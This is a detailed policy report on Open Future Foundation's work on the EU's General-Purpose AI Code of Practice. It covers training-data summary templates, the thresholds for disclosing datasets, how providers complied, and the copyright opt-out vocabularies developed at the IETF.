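# Open Future Foundation and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

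## The Code, how it was drafted, and Open Future's part in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in a process organised by the European Commission. It sets out practical steps for meeting the duties that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places on providers of these models. Providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in another way. The Commission's web page on the final text, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names 28 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed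 only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

Open Future, a small European think tank that works on copyright, data and AI policy, was one of roughly a thousand participants who commented on the drafts. It focused mainly on what AI companies must tell the public about their training data and how authors and publishers can keep their works out of that data.

### Open Future, its people and its money

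Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller founded Open Future in 2020 as a think tank for the "open movement", according to Tarkowski's *About me*. The term covers the campaigners and institutions behind free licences, open data and projects such as Wikipedia. Open Future is legally a Dutch foundation and is listed in the EU's lobbying register, according to its *Transparency* page. It had a staff of five and spent about €573,000 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In 2025 it had six people and spent about €622,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

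Two of Open Future's three co-directors wrote most of its work on the Code and the rules around it. Keller, the director of policy, covered copyright. He trained as a political scientist and ran civil-society advocacy on the EU's last big copyright reform from 2015 to 2019, according to the biography on Open Future's *Paul Keller* page. Zuzanna Warso, the director of research, covered transparency and was lead author of the June 2024 paper that proposed a blueprint for the public summary of training data (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). Their co-author, Maximilian Gahntz, works for the Mozilla Foundation.

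Keller also presides over COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based network that campaigns for a larger public domain and easier reuse of culture and knowledge. He helped found it in 2009, and Open Future is a member. This overlap makes it easy to credit one organisation with the other's statements. For instance, after the third draft of the Code, Keller objected in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI* that the draft reduced opt-outs to a matter of web crawling. COMMUNIA's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI* (2025) ends with the same argument in the same words, except that it has "our member Open Future" where Keller wrote "we". On other points COMMUNIA spoke for itself, and Open Future's agreement, though likely, is an inference.

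Some of the money for this work came from interested parties. The Mozilla Foundation gave $50,000 in 2024 for the work on transparency. Six AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business AWS) together paid €45,000, about 8% of Open Future's income that year, towards a series of workshops on opt-outs. Rightsholders' representatives also attended the workshops, and Open Future disclosed the payments itself. But the workshops informed its June 2024 policy brief on opt-outs, so companies that the rules would bind helped pay for the discussions behind its position. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund gave €46,375 for its work on the copyright provisions according to the annual report, or €41,375 according to the *Transparency* page.

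### Four duties and the instruments that serve them

Article 53(1) of the AI Act puts four duties on providers of GPAI models. Providers of certain open models are exempt from the first two.

| Duty | For whom | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Keep technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The Code's transparency chapter |
| (b) Give information to firms that build the model into their own systems | Those "downstream" firms | The Code's transparency chapter |
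| (c) Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Rightsholders, indirectly | The Code's copyright chapter |
| (d) Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training | The public | A template from the AI Office, separate from the Code |

The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees GPAI models, organised the drafting. The Code's third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few most advanced models, and Open Future's work hardly addresses it.

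The transparency chapter centres on the Model Documentation Form, a single document in which a provider records the information required by duties (a) and (b). In the first draft, this included the model's architecture, its training process, and the computing resources and energy used. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* explains that regulators need such information to monitor compliance, and that downstream firms need it to integrate the model and meet their own obligations. The form is not intended for people outside these groups, such as a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books.

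The summary under (d) is the part meant for her. Article 56 of the Act lists the summary's level of detail among the matters that a code of practice should cover, but the AI Office gave it a separate template instead. In its slides for the drafting group, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), the European AI Office explained that the template would set the minimum content for all GPAI models, whether or not their providers signed the Code, and that the Code could add voluntary commitments. The Commission published the finished template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

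Most of what Open Future published on transparency concerned this template, which is not part of the Code. The two processes overlapped once, on 17 January 2025, when the AI Office presented its outline of the template to Working Group 1, which drafted the Code's transparency and copyright rules, and invited replies of up to 500 words by the end of the month. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025) appeared on 29 January. There is no known statement by Open Future on the transparency chapter or its Model Documentation Form. That would fit its priorities, since the form gives information to regulators and business customers, and Open Future was arguing for disclosure to outsiders.

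### The copyright exception and the opt-out

Training a model involves copying very large numbers of texts, images and recordings, and copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for TDM, including for commercial purposes. But Article 4(3) lets rightsholders "opt out" by reserving their rights in an appropriate manner, which for material on the open web can mean a signal that software can read. The exception then no longer covers their works, and a developer needs a licence to copy them. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology.

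Open Future wanted to keep this arrangement. It called the 2019 balance "not perfect" but a good framework for training generative models, and thought it could defend the exception only if opt-outs and transparency about training data worked in practice. Keller's and Warso's subjects were therefore parts of the same argument. An opt-out is of little use if crawlers cannot read it, and rightsholders cannot tell whether a developer honoured it unless they can learn what went into the model.

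### The drafting, July 2024 to July 2025

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a call for participants and a public consultation. The call closed on 25 August, according to gov.ie's *European AI Office call to participate in first general-purpose AI Code* (2024). The consultation closed on 18 September with about 430 responses. The plenary, the full assembly of participants, first met online on 30 September. It had four working groups, three of them on the risks of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on the procedure, describes the chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts selected by the AI Office. They alone wrote the text. Working Group 1 had two pairs of them. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, and Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard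 signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025).

Three drafts followed. After each one, the working groups met online and participants commented in writing. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* puts each group at about 300 members. At a meeting, they could answer polls, type questions into a form or apply to speak, and the organisers selected ten speakers in advance. Participants gave feedback mainly through the written survey. For the first draft, they rated each measure on a four-point scale, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and could give reasons and proposals in boxes of 2,000 characters. Each organisation could file one response, and the AI Office promised to keep responses confidential. The survey excluded the training-data summary.

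The timetable was tight. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and the survey closed at noon on 28 November. COMMUNIA's response is time-stamped 11:01 that morning. Participants submitted 354 written comments on that draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, so much of the time for reading it fell during the Christmas holidays. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. Article 56 of the Act required a finished code by 2 May, but the final text did not come out until 10 July.

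The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, whether or not a provider had signed the Code. Enforcement was to start a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Commission's powers took effect as planned on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

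Model providers had more access than other participants. They had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed. The Commission justified this by calling providers the Code's "main addressees", and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with the whole plenary. With the third draft, the chairs announced that they also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). MediaLaws maintains that civil society never received such an invitation, and that providers were consulted further before the final text. It considers this a breach of Article 56, which it quotes as calling for the "involvement of all interested parties". The Article requires less than that and allows for much of the imbalance. It lets the AI Office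 invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, gives civil society and academia a supporting role, and asks that a code take due account of everyone's interests.

Civil society organisations made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half, according to *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, the European Partnership for Democracy's critical comment on the final Code. An organisation with five employees also had to read each draft and answer a long survey within two to four weeks.

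### What is on record about Open Future's participation

Open Future states that it joined the process in September 2024 and contributed actively to the working group on copyright and transparency. That statement is the only evidence cited here for its membership, but the Commission's page on the procedure links to a document about the participating organisations that might confirm it. Open Future was also in contact with the AI Office outside the formal meetings. On 20 November 2024, in the week when the working groups discussed the first draft, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation held a panel in Brussels on training-data transparency. According to Open Future's *From Code to Conduct*, Warso moderated, and the speakers were Gahntz, Sabrina Küspert of the AI Office, and representatives of Meta and the recording industry.

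No response by Open Future to any of the three surveys has been found, but it may still have sent some, since the AI Office treated responses as confidential. COMMUNIA published its own. Its response on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), covers the copyright measures in detail but leaves the questions on the transparency measures blank. COMMUNIA also had one of the speaking slots in Working Group 1 in January 2025, according to its *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Its published responses are the closest available record of what Open Future's circle told the chairs in the surveys, though they are not Open Future's own.

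Neither Open Future nor COMMUNIA signed the best-known civil society protest against the third draft, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. Its sixteen signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, objected that the draft had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and children optional. This objection concerned the safety chapter, so little can be inferred from the two organisations' absence about how they judged the draft as a whole.

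Both organisations claim some influence. Open Future reports that, in the context of the Code, the Commission picked up elements of its June 2024 brief on opt-outs, but does not specify which. In its annual report for 2025, revised from a report to a funder, COMMUNIA says the final text reflects its advocacy for users' rights. Such claims are hard to test because others often wanted the same changes. For example, COMMUNIA opposed a measure in the first draft that would have made providers pass copyright obligations on to their customers. According to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), several model providers opposed it at the same meeting. The second draft dropped the measure, and nothing public shows whose objection persuaded the chairs.

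Open Future's best-documented contribution came after the Code was finished. The copyright chapter left open which opt-out signals signatories must respect beyond robots.txt, the file websites use to instruct crawlers, and in December 2025 the Commission began a consultation to settle the question. Open Future's full response of 21 January 2026, *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), is public. In it, Open Future assessed the competing technical solutions one by one and proposed Keller for the workshops that were to agree on a list.

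## The public summary of training data

The European Parliament proposed the duty to publish a summary of training data after authors' and publishers' organisations raised concerns about generative models trained on protected works. In June 2024 Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation set out to widen the duty's purpose. *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) argued that the summary should serve anyone with a legitimate interest in knowing what went into a model.

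### Who the summary is for

Their policy brief lists several such groups. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to see, correct or delete data about themselves, but they can't exercise that right against a developer unless they know it holds their data. Researchers can't replicate an experiment or trace a bias to its source without knowing the training data. People who have been discriminated against by an AI system need evidence for a complaint, and consumer groups need to know a model's likely errors before they can warn anyone. Smaller developers could learn where good data comes from.

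The AI Act supports this reading, at least in part. Recital 107, the passage in the preamble that explains the duty, describes the summary as helping "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" enforce their rights under EU law. The word "including" leaves room for others. But the description fits a person who wants a company to delete her data better than a start-up looking for training data, because only the person is enforcing a right. Warso and colleagues concede that the right to science does not oblige private companies to share their data.

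The recital is much less helpful to Open Future on the amount of detail. It says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and gives "the main data collections or sets" as an example of what to list. The brief softens this by presenting "overly technical", in quotation marks, as the thing to avoid, although the recital contains no such phrase. It then calls for enough technical detail to give every group meaningful insight.

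The recital also requires taking "due account" of trade secrets. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, wanted these safeguarded "at all costs". Warso and Gahntz responded with a two-step test in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). First, a company must show that a type of information meets the definition in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive: it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A dataset that anyone can download does not meet this definition. Second, even a real trade secret may have to give way to an overriding public interest, and the directive allows EU law to require disclosure on that ground.

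The test is sensible, but it fits poorly with Warso and Gahntz's argument from competition, made in the same article, that information about data sources would be valuable to start-ups. If they are right, some of that information probably has commercial value because it is secret, and the only argument for publishing it is the public interest.

### The blueprint

The brief included a draft template. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) revised it that September after comments from experts and a workshop. Version 2.0 has four parts.

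The summary opens with the overall size of the training data, which providers give in works, datasets, gigabytes and tokens. Tokens are the small units into which software called a tokeniser cuts text and other data. Providers also explain how their tokeniser works.

Next comes a list of every dataset used in training. Each entry has a name and link, a size, a share of the total, an owner or curator, a subject (people or objects, for instance), a modality such as text or video, and the languages covered. Providers also state any special purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. They then identify where the data came from, with different details for each source:

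- For data scraped from the web, they name the crawlers, explain how these chose their starting pages and links, and give "a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100 000 domains" for each modality.
- For public repositories, they give the source and any licence.
- For licensed works and proprietary databases, they add whether the licence is exclusive.
- For user data, they name the products that collected it.
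- For synthetic data, which AI models or other software generated, they describe the method.
- For anything else, such as crowdsourced material, they explain how they obtained it.

For every source, providers also need to give a date range and explain how they complied with copyright law and opt-outs. If personal data are involved, providers state their legal basis for using the data and how they protect people's rights.

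In the third part, on diversity, providers describe what they did to make the data representative and, where feasible, estimate the shares of different languages, regions and other categories.

The last part, on processing, is the most technical. Providers explain how they chose what to include and what to remove, in enough detail for readers to understand why. They describe how they anonymised personal data, or justify not doing so, and how they drew samples from larger datasets. They also explain how they labelled data, including how they recruited crowdworkers and what task they gave them.

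The revised blueprint dropped the June version's question on ethical review and added crawler names, the size of each dataset and a separate entry for synthetic data. It was still much closer to full technical documentation than to the summary that the recital describes.

### The AI Office's outline and the joint reply

The European AI Office presented a far shorter outline on 17 January 2025. Its slides described the principle as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". According to the slides, model providers in the 2024 consultation opposed disclosing precise percentages, specific processing steps or individual works, while rightsholders and NGOs wanted every work listed. Open Future's blueprint fell between these positions because it covered datasets and domains but not individual works.

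Under the outline, providers would report the amount of text in tokens or bytes, the number of images, and the minutes of audio or video. They would also give an overall size for each of six kinds of source. They would name a dataset only if it was "main/large", meaning above 5%, and was either public or a private dataset acquired from a third party other than a rightsholder. For scraped data, they would list the top 10% of domains for each modality. The section on processing covered opt-outs and the removal of content that the provider itself considered "unwanted".

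Open Future and Mozilla replied on 29 January. They asked for a list of all datasets and a date range for each source, since readers can't tell much from a single range about whether a model is out of date. They wanted sizes in gigabytes as well as tokens, so that readers could compare modalities. They also wanted a link to the tokeniser or a description of it, because different tokenisers produce different counts from the same text. They objected that the section on processing served only copyright holders. Without information on anonymisation, for example, people can't judge whether a developer trained on their personal data.

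Their most practical objection was to the 5% threshold for listing a dataset. In the slides, this is a share of "the overall data in this category", so a public dataset is measured against all public datasets, not all training data. Suppose a provider uses 10 terabytes of public datasets, including one of 2 terabytes (the numbers are invented). That dataset is 20% of the category, so it goes on the list. If the provider splits it into five parts of 400 gigabytes, each part is 4% and none goes on the list. Open Future's example was Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, which a provider could divide by language or by domain ending, such as .be and .com. The threshold could also fail when no one splits a dataset, since a provider with 25 public datasets of 4% each would have nothing to list.

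Open Future also pointed out that text takes up less space than images or video, so a single threshold for all of them would leave text datasets underreported. It said that if the AI Office would not require a full list, it should at least set the threshold "significantly lower".

### The final template and Warso's verdict

The European Commission's July 2025 template lowered the threshold to 3%, applied it to each modality separately, and ruled out splitting datasets to avoid disclosure. These changes closely match Open Future's objections, although 111 stakeholders had commented and others may have raised the same points. In other respects the template was weaker than the outline, because it replaced exact sizes with three broad ranges and dropped the sizes for each kind of source.

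| Subject | Blueprint 2.0 | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Works, tokens, datasets and gigabytes | One of three ranges per modality |
| Public datasets | All, with size and share of total | Those above 3% of public data in a modality; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed works | Source, licence, exclusivity | Whether there are any, and the modality |
| Other private datasets | Source, licence, exclusivity | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
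| Scraped domains | Top 5% or 100,000 per modality | Top 10% by size of content; for smaller firms, 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| Synthetic data | Method and date of generation | Names of the models used, if on the market; information about others |
| Dates | Range for each source | Latest date overall; collection period for scraped data |
| Diversity | Steps taken; proportions where feasible | Languages; other traits where information is readily available |
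| Personal data | Legal basis, safeguards, anonymisation | No dedicated field |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, labelling and their effects | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content |

In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (30 July 2025), Warso saw her organisation's influence in the coverage of all stages of training, the categories of data sources, and the range of interests that the Commission recognised.

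The first claim is the strongest, and the texts support it better than she showed. The Commission's explanatory notice covers nearly the same interests as the June 2024 brief, sometimes in the same words. Both refer to researchers or academic institutions being able to "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of AI, and both describe a balance struck "while respecting the rights of all parties concerned". The most likely explanation is that the Commission's drafters used the brief. The other two claims are harder to judge. Recital 107 already mentions both pre-training and training, and many people would arrive at similar categories of sources. Others were also working on the template, including Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024), who reported on it to France's advisory council on copyright.

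Warso thought the substance had been "watered down", with ranges that were too broad, minimal disclosure of licensed data, and general descriptions of processing that allowed empty answers. A company could technically comply by writing that it had "implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". She blamed industry lobbying and a growing preference in Brussels for simpler rules.

The Commission gave a different explanation in its notice. The Act requires only a summary, so disclosing the specific works used would go beyond what it requires. The template requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and it protects commercially sensitive information about how companies select their data. Licensed works need little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. This last reason is a fair answer to rightsholders, but not to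 the researchers and competitors whose interests the Commission also recognises, since they haven't seen the contracts. The Commission's case is stronger on processing, because much of what the blueprint covered there is technical detail of the kind the recital sets aside.

Warso also criticised the timetable, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. She called this a loophole for the systems then dominating the market, such as GPT-4, and feared that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to get the same delay. But the date comes from Article 111 of the AI Act, which sets it for all the duties on older GPAI models, so the AI Office did not choose it. The Commission itself decided to let providers of those models leave gaps in the summary, with a justification, where the information is missing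 or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

### Which domains are in the top 10%?

Much of Warso's article is about one field, in which providers must list the top 10% of scraped domains by size of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". The January outline had required the top 10% for each modality. Warso argued that the new wording would let a company pool all its sources in one list, which could hide the main sources of a whole modality. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule.

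An invented example shows how much the interpretation matters. A provider has scraped 1,000 domains, each with only one type of content, and must name 100 of them. For the list ranked by files, each web page takes up 10 kilobytes, each image 1 megabyte and each video 500 megabytes.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains scraped | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Data per domain | 1 GB | 5 GB | 200 GB |
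| Named in one list, ranked by bytes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Named in one list, ranked by number of files | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Named in three separate lists | 80 | 15 | 5 |

In Warso's example, text dominates the training data and crowds out the sources of images and video. If the invented provider's list is ranked by bytes, every text domain drops off instead, and a newspaper would not find its own website there. The unit of measurement therefore determines which sources stay hidden. The word "size" suggests bytes, but Warso noted that the template does not specify a measure and that companies could choose the one that reveals least.

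A list without any text would hardly be "representative", so a provider that relied on one would have a weak case, but the template gives no method for making a list representative. The separate lists that Warso wanted would largely solve the problem, because text would be compared only with other text. Her blueprint was less precise than she claimed, however. It did not specify when the 5% figure applied and when the 100,000 figure did, or what measure providers should use to weight the list.

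### What providers have published

For months, the largest developers published no summaries. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published by Open Future in December 2025, Warso and Keller reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a brief passage on training data in their technical documents. They suspected that the companies were delaying until enforcement began in August 2026. They thought the companies might also be reluctant to show that they all train on much the same material, namely everything publicly available. If the companies do train on the same material, full summaries would give away no real secrets.

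Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the few summaries that existed. They turned the template into 242 checks, scored each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and weighted the scores by importance. They used the checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness to grade transparency, and those on accessibility and comprehension to grade usefulness. One evaluator scored each document and a second verified the scores.

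By January 2026 they had found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus, a Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The other three, from Hugging Face, Bria AI and the Polish project SpeakLeash, scored at least 82% for transparency and 71% for usefulness. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues concluded in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies could do what small teams had done.

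The study is not independent of Open Future's campaign. Mozilla funded it, Gahntz had co-written the blueprint, and the acknowledgements thank Warso. Its grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, so they cannot show whether the template itself is too weak. Bria AI, for example, received an A for usefulness for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

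The big developers started publishing as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office's powers took effect. AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the study, counted 39 summaries on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, and the group thinks another 46 models need one but lack it. Small open projects still have the best grades. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta get C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness.

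OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms several of Warso's fears. OpenAI selected the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. These ranges have no upper limit, so readers learn only that the text, for instance, exceeded 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl, and did not specify which of its many releases it used. OpenAI wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers", which is close to the empty sentence Warso had imagined a year earlier.

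The domain list was worse than she had feared, because OpenAI named only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", and no actual domains. In August the AI Accountability Lab had found that no provider identified the specific websites it crawled. The template's wording is ambiguous, but both readings require actual domain names.

The AI Office decides whether such answers comply and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered copyright, among other subjects. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office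 is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish a summary.

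## The copyright chapter and machine-readable opt-outs

Open Future's main interest in the Code's copyright chapter was the opt-out. Most of the chapter's measures changed substantially between November 2024 and July 2025.

### The measures, draft by draft

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out signals other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts | Best efforts | Full commitment, for formal standards and agreed protocols |
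| Datasets from third parties | Due diligence before signing a contract | Separate checks for private and public datasets | A limited check | No check |
| Infringing output | Avoid overfitting; customers promise to prevent copies (both only encouraged) | Best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Technical safeguards against infringing copies |
| Information on opt-out compliance | Providers publish it | Providers publish it | Rightsholders can obtain it, for example through publication | Providers publish it and announce updates |

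COMMUNIA published Keller's mixed assessment of the third draft on 21 March 2025, and Open Future published it three days later. Keller called two of the changes significant improvements.

The second draft of the Code asked providers to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had lawful access to the works they copied. According to COMMUNIA, rightsholders thought this weakened the law, because the text and data mining exception covers only lawfully accessible works, whatever efforts a developer makes. COMMUNIA itself worried that the measure went further than the law, because it would have required developers to investigate, when they can arguably comply just by not using illegal means. The third draft replaced the measure with a promise not to circumvent technical protection, such as copy protection.

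The other improvement concerned overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. The second draft required providers to try to prevent output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA objected that similar output often doesn't infringe copyright, which doesn't protect an artist's style and has exceptions for parody and quotation. The third draft covered only memorisation that led a model to produce infringing output repeatedly.

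The final text omits that wording because the chair came to doubt that "memorisation" had any legal meaning. It instead requires safeguards against output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner". This makes infringement the test, as COMMUNIA wanted, but providers can choose their safeguards, so they could still use the output filters that COMMUNIA had opposed since the first draft.

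Keller complained that signatories were now only encouraged to publish information about their compliance. The final text partly reversed this. Publishing a summary of the copyright policy is still voluntary, but Measure 1.3(4) commits signatories to make public which crawlers they use and how they comply with opt-outs.

### Data that the provider did not crawl

Keller's main objection was that the measures on opt-outs and piracy applied only to data obtained by "crawling the World Wide Web", which means using software that visits websites and copies their pages. His example was Meta, which had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download large collections of books, many of them pirated. BitTorrent is not web crawling, so a signatory could do the same without breaching its promise to keep its crawlers away from piracy sites. Article 53(1)(c), by contrast, requires a policy for complying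 with copyright law however a provider gets its data.

He overstated the point slightly when he wrote that data obtained in any other way was "not covered by the code of practice", because the third draft still had its limited check on third-party datasets. His statement became accurate when the final text dropped that check. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of* (2025) reports that the chairs removed it after criticism from every category of stakeholder. Measure 1.3(2) now contains a reminder, but no added commitment, that copyright law, including opt-outs, still applies to content that third parties crawled and a signatory used.

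Common Crawl, the only dataset that OpenAI named in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, is a better and more ordinary example of the gap than pirated books. The TDM exception requires lawful access, so a developer that trains on pirated copies can hardly rely on it, whether or not the authors opted out. A separate organisation crawled the pages in Common Crawl, and the opt-out commitments cover only crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. A signatory could therefore keep every commitment and still train on pages whose owners had reserved their rights. It might be breaking copyright law, and the AI Office could question its policy under the Act, but no measure in the Code deals with the problem.

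### An opt-out tied to the use of a work

Open Future had proposed a different approach on 7 March 2025, four days before the third draft came out. In Open Future's *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training* (2025), Keller argued for standard terms that rightsholders could use to state which uses of a work they prohibit. The opt-out would then mean the same thing however a developer obtained the work.

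The vocabulary has three categories. The widest is text and data mining, defined as in the Copyright Directive. AI training is a subset of text and data mining, and generative AI training is a subset of AI training that covers only models that can produce synthetic content.

Suppose a photographer puts pictures of street markets online. One company's software counts the plastic bags in them, another company trains a model to recognise fruit, and a third trains an image generator. The photographer's choice of category determines which of them must leave the pictures alone:

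| Opt-out from | Counting bags | Fruit-recognition model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and data mining | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| AI training | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Generative AI training | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The idea came from Open Future's *Considerations for implementing rightholder opt-outs by AI model developers* (2024). Rightsholders had made clear that they wanted to keep their works out of generative models but not out of search engines, which also use AI, and a simple yes-or-no opt-out could not express that.

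Keller based a legal argument for the vocabulary on a Hamburg appeal court's ruling in a case against LAION, which compiles training datasets. The court held that a machine-readable opt-out must be one that software can act on. In *LAION Round 2*, published by Wolters Kluwer, he reasoned that software can't do this reliably at scale unless the terms mean the same thing everywhere. LAION had made much the same argument in its defence. Developers can therefore use the lack of an agreed vocabulary as a reason to disregard opt-outs.

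A vocabulary alone would not have covered copies of a work obtained from other sources. If the photographer writes "no generative AI training" in her website's robots.txt file, the instruction does not carry over when someone copies a picture to another site. The 2024 brief therefore also proposed a public registry, in which rightsholders would record opt-outs under codes calculated from the works. A developer could check any file against the registry, wherever it came from. Under its proposal, developers would also look for other copies of an opted-out work in the data for future models. In its analysis of the first draft, COMMUNIA added that developers should not have to make existing models "unlearn" a work, which it considered technically infeasible.

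### The vocabulary at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt, formed a working group on AI preferences in early 2025. In late April the group adopted Open Future's vocabulary as its starting point, and its chairs appointed Keller and Martin Thomson of Mozilla as editors. According to Open Future's *IETF working group will further develop our proposal for an opt-out vocabulary* (2025), they were to finish by August, when the AI Act's duties for GPAI models took effect. Participants already wanted less European wording and new categories for search and for "inference", the use of content by a model that has finished training.

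After a two-day meeting in London in July, the group's chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, according to *Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025)*. It did not hold. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, attributes the breakdown to several disputes:

- Publishers wanted to be able to refuse AI-generated summaries of their articles. AI developers opposed this, and public-interest groups feared that it would give publishers more control than copyright does.
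- Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses. Developers that run search engines replied that search now relies too heavily on AI to separate the two.
- Some participants thought the TDM category would block too many legitimate uses. Others wanted a broad category because generative AI had arrived before anyone could opt out of it.

The Code made agreement harder. Signatories must follow robots.txt and "any subsequent version" of it that the IETF shows to be feasible, and some participants saw this as an EU attempt to turn a global technical standard into regulation. Keller disagreed, partly because the vocabulary is not a version of robots.txt. But the participants' concern had some basis, because the same working group was deciding how to express AI preferences in robots.txt.

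After two more contentious meetings, in Zurich and Montreal, the chairs cut the draft to two categories, "foundation model production" and "search". The first resembles Open Future's generative AI category, but the chairs dropped Open Future's two broader categories. The group did not agree on the shorter draft either. IETF notes from March 2026 record that a final call for consensus had failed and that the chairs wanted a "Minimum Viable Product". The group's revised deadline was August 2026. That month's version, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), opens with a warning in capitals that its contents do not reflect consensus.

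Meanwhile, companies produced their own vocabularies. In July 2025 a group of mostly American publishers released the first version of Really Simple Licensing, a system for setting licence terms and charging AI companies. In September Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced signals for search, AI input and AI training. Keller worried that such systems would give site owners, who often don't hold the copyright, more control over public material than the law does.

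### What signatories must respect

Under Measure 1.3(1)(a), signatories use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. Under (b), they identify and comply with other machine-readable opt-outs, which may be attached to a location, such as a website, or to an individual file. An opt-out protocol counts under (b) only if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it, or if it is state-of-the-art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in a process run at EU level.

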